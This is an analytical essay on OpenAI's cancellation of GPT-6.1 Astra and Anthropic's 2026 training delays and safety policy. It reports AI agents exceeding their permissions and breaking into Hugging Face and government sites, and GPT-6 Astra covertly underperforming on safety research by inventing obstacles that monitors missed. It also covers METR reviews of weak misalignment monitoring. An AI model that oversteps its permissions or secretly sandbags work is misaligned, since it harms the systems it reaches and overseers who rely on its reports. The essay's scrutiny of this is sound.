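Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "laziness", or giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. An access error may be a glitch that the model should work around or a limit that it should respect. A model trained to persist may treat more of these errors as glitches. As with the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, a change that made the product more useful to customers seems to have come with a fault. This time the reviewers had measurements of the fault to weigh against the benefit.

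Jain's phrase "didn't quite" suggests that OpenAI stopped the launch over a fairly narrow failure. If she described the results accurately, this is better evidence that the review stage is binding than stopping a model that failed badly would have been. Everyone involved has more reason to approve a model that nearly passes. Her statement gave no test scores, though, so outsiders can't check how narrow the failure was.

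OpenAI's public explanation also did not identify who made the decision. Jain spoke for the company, but the final decision on a release rests with the chief executive or someone he designates. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers won an argument with people who wanted to launch, which would have tested the reviewers' power, or whether nobody senior wanted to launch after seeing the results.

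The decision also covered only the public release. Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company too, but she used the phrase "extremely high bar" only for models it ships to users. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have passed them too. After July, a model that oversteps its permissions is also a concern inside the company, where it might have access to sensitive systems.

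At the conference, OpenAI upgraded its smaller model, Sol, to version 6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If the cancelled model would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra.

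### Why this review held

OpenAI had released models despite reviewers' doubts before. Possible reasons it cancelled this one include the recent accidents, public and political scrutiny, the company's plans to sell shares, the strong model it already had on sale, and the better tests it had built since July.

Several of these could have worked together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model on sale brings in $100 million a week and its successor would bring in $110 million. Waiting seven weeks then costs $70 million. If the successor's faults raise the chance of a $1 billion scandal by 10 percentage points, their expected cost is $100 million, so waiting is cheaper. If the company had no older model to sell, waiting would cost $770 million, and it would launch. If its leaders thought the faults raised the chance of a scandal by only 2 points, the expected cost would be $20 million,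 and they would launch even with the older model on sale. In this example, OpenAI waits only if it already has a good product on the market and its leaders believe the faults make a scandal much more likely.

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, GPT-6 Astra had been out for 25 days, and OpenAI had released two cheaper versions of GPT-6 six days earlier. Agents using its models had got into Hugging Face, US government websites and an Australian health statistics portal. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to exceed its permissions, the same kind of fault that had caused those incidents. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI apologised to Australia for its handling of the portal case, and the UK institute published its report on Astra.

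Having an older model on sale isn't enough by itself to make OpenAI delay a release. OpenAI had one in April 2025, when it launched the flattering update, and in December 2025, when executives overruled employees who wanted more time for GPT-5.2. In December, however, Google had just overtaken OpenAI on a public ranking. OpenAI's leaders may be much more patient when the model they already sell is ahead of its rivals.

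General alarm after the Hugging Face breach doesn't fully explain the cancellation either. About two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, it released the August ChatGPT update despite the worse result on a self-harm test, so a measured fault wasn't enough to stop a release. The August and September cases differ in two ways. Trials with real users had given OpenAI a reason to doubt the August test, and the September fault, unlike the August one, matched the accidents that governments were asking about. The evidence doesn't show which difference mattered more.

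The effect of the stock market is harder to determine. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing for expected listings. By November OpenAI had postponed its listing until the following year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The postponement could have relieved the pressure to show growth, but only if OpenAI had decided on it before 28 September, and Bloomberg doesn't give the date. A planned listing could also have encouraged caution, because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid a scandal. Since a listing could explain either releasing or cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, it doesn't explain much about why OpenAI cancelled it.

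The threat of resignations may also have influenced OpenAI's September decision, though nobody has reported that it did. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused in August. Several people who had led safety work there had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor.

Publicity explains why OpenAI announced the cancellation better than it explains the cancellation itself. The news made the company look careful in a bad week, but OpenAI seems not to have promised GPT-6.1 Astra to customers, so it could have skipped the version number without announcing it. The lack of a public release date also made the model easier to cancel than GPT-4o would have been, since OpenAI had planned GPT-4o's launch party before testing began. OpenAI may have quietly dropped other models that failed review,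 in which case outsiders underestimate how often its reviews stop a release.

OpenAI's internal records could help distinguish between these explanations, especially any notes on who wanted to launch and what they gave up. Without those records, the best test would be whether OpenAI releases a model with similar faults when a rival is ahead and it has nothing strong to sell in the meantime.

### Poor work that monitors missed

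On 4 November, OpenAI reported a fault in GPT-6 Astra that its review had missed. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they asked it to help with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capability research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

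The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI conceded that the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly, such as those that involved teaching other models to evade monitors. The problem was that Astra did worse work without disclosing it. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning but couldn't identify the cause.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, perhaps partly because it caused so few of the failures. Astra failed about 90 of 100 items described as safety research, and it would have failed about 84 of them under the other description. Only about 6 of the 90 failures, or 7%, came from the difference in effort, so a monitor that checks one failure at a time is nearly always checking an honest one. The pattern appears only when somebody runs the same tasks under both descriptions and compares the totals.

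As part of the release review, the UK institute had tested for something close to this and found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research and very few refusals to help with it. The system card warned that Astra could underperform undetected when told to, but not that it might do so without instructions. The finding matters for later reviews because OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon and already uses models to monitor other models. If a model quietly does worse work on such tasks, its developer may end up with weaker tests for the next model without knowing it.

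In August, OpenAI promised to extend its framework to cover training as well as release. It revised its rules in November, and the new document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers release, research and internal use. OpenAI also told Axios that month that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A fixed rule would improve on September's unpublished standard if it stated how much worse than its predecessor a model may be, and on which tests, before OpenAI has to hold it back.

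### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two weeks after the underperformance report. It has a Critical rating for hacking and is OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for speeding up AI research, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters as a result. Before launch, it had also replaced a version of the model after SecureBio's testing showed that it rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. Testers' findings had visibly changed an Astra release twice in two months.

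OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Lower costs also help attackers. In December the UK institute reported that both Astra models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a successful run typically cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

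The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. The results therefore support OpenAI's Critical rating but don't show that its protections fail. They also concern what GPT-6.2 Astra can do when told to attack, which is not the problem that led to GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation. Running the institute's supply-chain scenarios on GPT-6.2 Astra would test more directly whether the extra weeks produced a model that stays within its permissions.

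## Anthropic in 2026: delays the company imposed on itself

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after testing the finished model. Anthropic acted earlier in the process that autumn, by postponing the training of a new model. In February it had dropped its promise to pause whenever its protections fell behind its models, so no rule required this delay.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and matched them to standards of protection called AI Safety Levels. If a model crossed a threshold before the protections were ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back or pause.

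The company revised the policy twice in 2025 and left the promise to pause in place both times. In March it divided its threshold for AI that does AI research into two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration", roughly two years of average progress in one year. In May Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. About a week later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with Level 3 protections. Few companies can stop a skilled insider, so the new standard may just have been more realistic. But Anthropic lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it, as one would expect under release pressure.

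Until late 2025 the policy had mattered mainly for human misuse of models, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report was practice for possible future rules about models that misbehave on their own, and it judged the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour to be very low but not fully negligible.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause because rivals might not pause. The company replaced it with regular risk reports, a published roadmap of safety goals, and points at which senior people must approve big advances. It also listed separately what it would do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should have to do.

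Critics thought Anthropic had given up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that the new document is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. The split between the two lists is also awkward. Anthropic presents the industry list as what it would take to keep AI safe, so if it does less than that, its protections fall short by its own account. The analyst Peter Wildeford said this would be a sign that the company's experiment in governing itself had largely failed.

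The November delay shows that a company with a flexible policy can still delay a release. But in February Anthropic lost a way to assure anyone in advance that it would. Its staff also lost a rule they could point to, so anyone who wants a delay now has to win the argument each time.

California can't easily fill the gap. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, said this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the state can hold Anthropic only to the weaker of its two documents.

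Anthropic has also kept editing its main policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Updating a threshold is reasonable when the science changes, but outsiders should look closely at any change a company makes while its models are approaching the threshold.

### METR's reviews of the risk reports

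Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, so its safety policy now depends heavily on its risk reports. METR has reviewed parts of two of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was low. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them.

In the August report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It reasoned that the models probably had no strong abilities that testers had missed, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little damage, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

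METR published a review of this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

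A hypothetical example shows why the doubt about methods is serious. Suppose one developer in ten has dangerous models, and a method gives a low-risk result for 95% of the safe developers and 60% of the dangerous ones. A low-risk result then reduces the chance that a developer's models are dangerous only from 10% to about 7%.

The October review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed no conclusions.

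Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for its review of another part of the report, on AI that speeds up AI research. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

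Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought the main cause was probably AI's own help with research. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and METR disclosed that the public text omitted some of the findings most important to its view of the risk.

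Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The 2025 policy's definition of that threshold was close to a doubling of the rate of progress, although METR used a more recent baseline. Under the 2025 policy, crossing it without stronger protections would have meant a pause, but now Anthropic mostly has to explain itself in a risk report.

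METR's findings point to the same problem. Safety that depends on a model's limited abilities lasts only until the company trains a more capable model, and Anthropic was doing that faster than before. This is a good reason to fix the monitoring before starting the next big training run.

### Two essays on pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been making a broader version of this argument since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must make models more capable at a slower pace so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

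Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so there was little to study. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he believed an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic countries coordinate on standards and the pace of development, and that they then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

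On 30 November, Amodei announced several delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in *pretraining* Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and protection against theft than it could then provide. He could extend the delay if he was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

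Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks to internal and commercial launches had caused "costly delays". Of these measures, the pause is the closest to a binding review stage, because it ends when the filters are good enough rather than on a set date.

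Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that "advances the frontier" and letting that model help develop stronger successors, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The CEO, Dario Amodei, calls this an experiment. He wants Congress to require every company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, and to mandate testing and give the government power to block dangerous releases and training runs.

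According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had already held back one model, Mythos, from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the announced measures would delay powerful AI. It used its own computer model of AI progress, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, and compared when certain milestones would be reached with and without each measure. The figures below, from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), are medians from a very wide range of results.

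| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late, and other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every model improvement, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |

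The pretraining delay has a small effect mainly because research doesn't stop. Staff keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use them. Anthropic loses the help the new model would have given its researchers by arriving earlier. For a rough illustration, if that model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would set research back by 6% of 42 days, or about 2.5 days. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than modeled.

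The 14-day wait applies to each new model in turn, so the delays add up. As long as Anthropic keeps to it, the wait delays the arrival of powerful AI by more than the six-week postponement does. The 60–90-day estimate is generous because it assumes that the rule covers every small improvement. The actual rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which models qualify.

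Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He acknowledged in the essay's notes that smaller-scale research continues and makes up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He and Lifland can both be right, because a product that comes out six weeks late can lose customers to a rival even if the technology as a whole arrives only days later. The delay may therefore hurt Anthropic's business much more than it slows AI down.

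By METR's estimate, if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it could stop improving them for six weeks and still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at the old speed.

The forecasts don't cover what people might discover during a wait. If testers take 60 days on average to find a new kind of danger, the rough rate used earlier, they would have a 21% chance of finding one within 14 days and a 63% to 78% chance within 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is only about ten business days, half the time that the AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs. The 14-day wait is a useful trial, but most of it will produce little information if Anthropic doesn't have testers ready on the first day.

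Lifland would go much further and wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build superintelligent AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

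### Rivals, investors and staff

Anthropic's strategy gives it a reason not to fall behind. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices to win customers and recruits, and he concedes that this works better if Anthropic is in the lead. Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment by the company that "you can't do safety from second place."

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued against Anthropic stopping alone. If there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60% chance when a rival does, then dropping out is a bad bet. That conclusion requires Anthropic to be much safer than its rivals, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge.

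Calvin also pointed to $500 billion in deals for computing power. A company that has agreed to pay for chips has to earn money from them, so it can postpone one training run more easily than it can stop all research.

Anthropic's stock market listing could have added to the pressure. Its shares began trading on 19 November after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The political scientist Dave Karpf wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay the listing. Anthropic also kept to its schedule for the products that bring in money now, releasing new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing. The run it postponed would have produced nothing to sell for some time.

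The delay was probably real, though. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing about the announcement, reports that Anthropic had already warned investors in its October share filing that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in the filing could have exposed the company to lawsuits. But the filing described the delay as a risk, while the public announcement a month later presented it as evidence of Anthropic's caution.

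Investors didn't visibly punish the company for the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some funds had to buy the stock because an index provider was adding it to its global indexes at that day's close, so it is unclear how much of the rise was a response to the delay. The company was also facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

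Anthropic's ownership structure limits what impatient shareholders can do. According to Fortune's account of the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own company stock. On almost everything else, a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it.

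Outside shareholders therefore can't vote to force a launch. They can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money for chips and would cut the value of employees' stock. The structure also leaves the founders as free to rush a launch as to delay one. The trustees have the least financial reason to hurry, but under the safety policy they usually learn of a decision to go ahead only after it has been made.

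Some of the pressure to slow down came from employees. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. Amodei published his essay six days after the Axios report.

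Axios's report is evidence of what staff believe, and only indirect evidence that the models are dangerous. Still, these employees have seen results that outsiders haven't, and their shares and jobs give them reasons to want releases to go ahead. The measures Anthropic announced address only some of their concerns. The company can keep using a model internally while it delays the public release, and the 14-day wait restricts only one use of the model.

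### The legal risk of slowing down together

Rivals could delay more easily if they all did so at once, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

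If companies agreed to hold back better products, subscribers could have a grievance, because they would be paying the same price for less. But leaders who separately argue for caution in public haven't necessarily agreed on anything, and the plaintiffs will have to show that they did. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome guidance from regulators.

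Anthropic avoided the problem in November by acting alone. This also limited the delay's effect, since no other company had to match it. A law that applied to every developer would remove the legal risk and much of the competitive disadvantage, which is one reason Amodei wants his waiting period in legislation.

### What has to fill the time

Anthropic says it is doing much more than waiting during the six-week delay, which would otherwise leave it training the same model with the same protections in January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. If 100 of them worked on safety for just those six weeks, they would do about 12 person-years of work. Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive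 models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and begun replacing outside software with its own.

Fixing old security flaws is the kind of maintenance that Repenning and Sterman found companies put off when they are behind schedule. It suits a short delay because staff can finish it and count what they have fixed. It needs to happen before training, since thieves can steal a model as soon as the company starts to build it. Better security would make people safer even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

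Alignment is harder to improve on a deadline. Anthropic says it is improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and that before adopting new methods it is checking whether they will make models harder to monitor. These steps are sensible, but nobody knows how much safer they will make its models. Six weeks is also only about a tenth of the shortest extension that Amodei said could make a real difference.

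Anthropic could have moved the staff without delaying the run. The delay adds time to finish the security work before the run and frees people who would otherwise be working on pretraining. But if those people return to their old teams in January, the effort that METR found lacking in October may shrink again just as the more capable model arrives.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was going to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer both points, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't received the full employee-like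 access Anthropic promised, partly because the company has trade secrets to protect. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators to banking supervisors, who have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Anthropic could make its delay much easier to judge by publishing, before January, the security and monitoring standards it must meet for training to begin. It could then ask METR to repeat its October review against those standards. If METR still found the monitoring weak, Anthropic would have to choose publicly between extending the delay and going ahead despite the finding.
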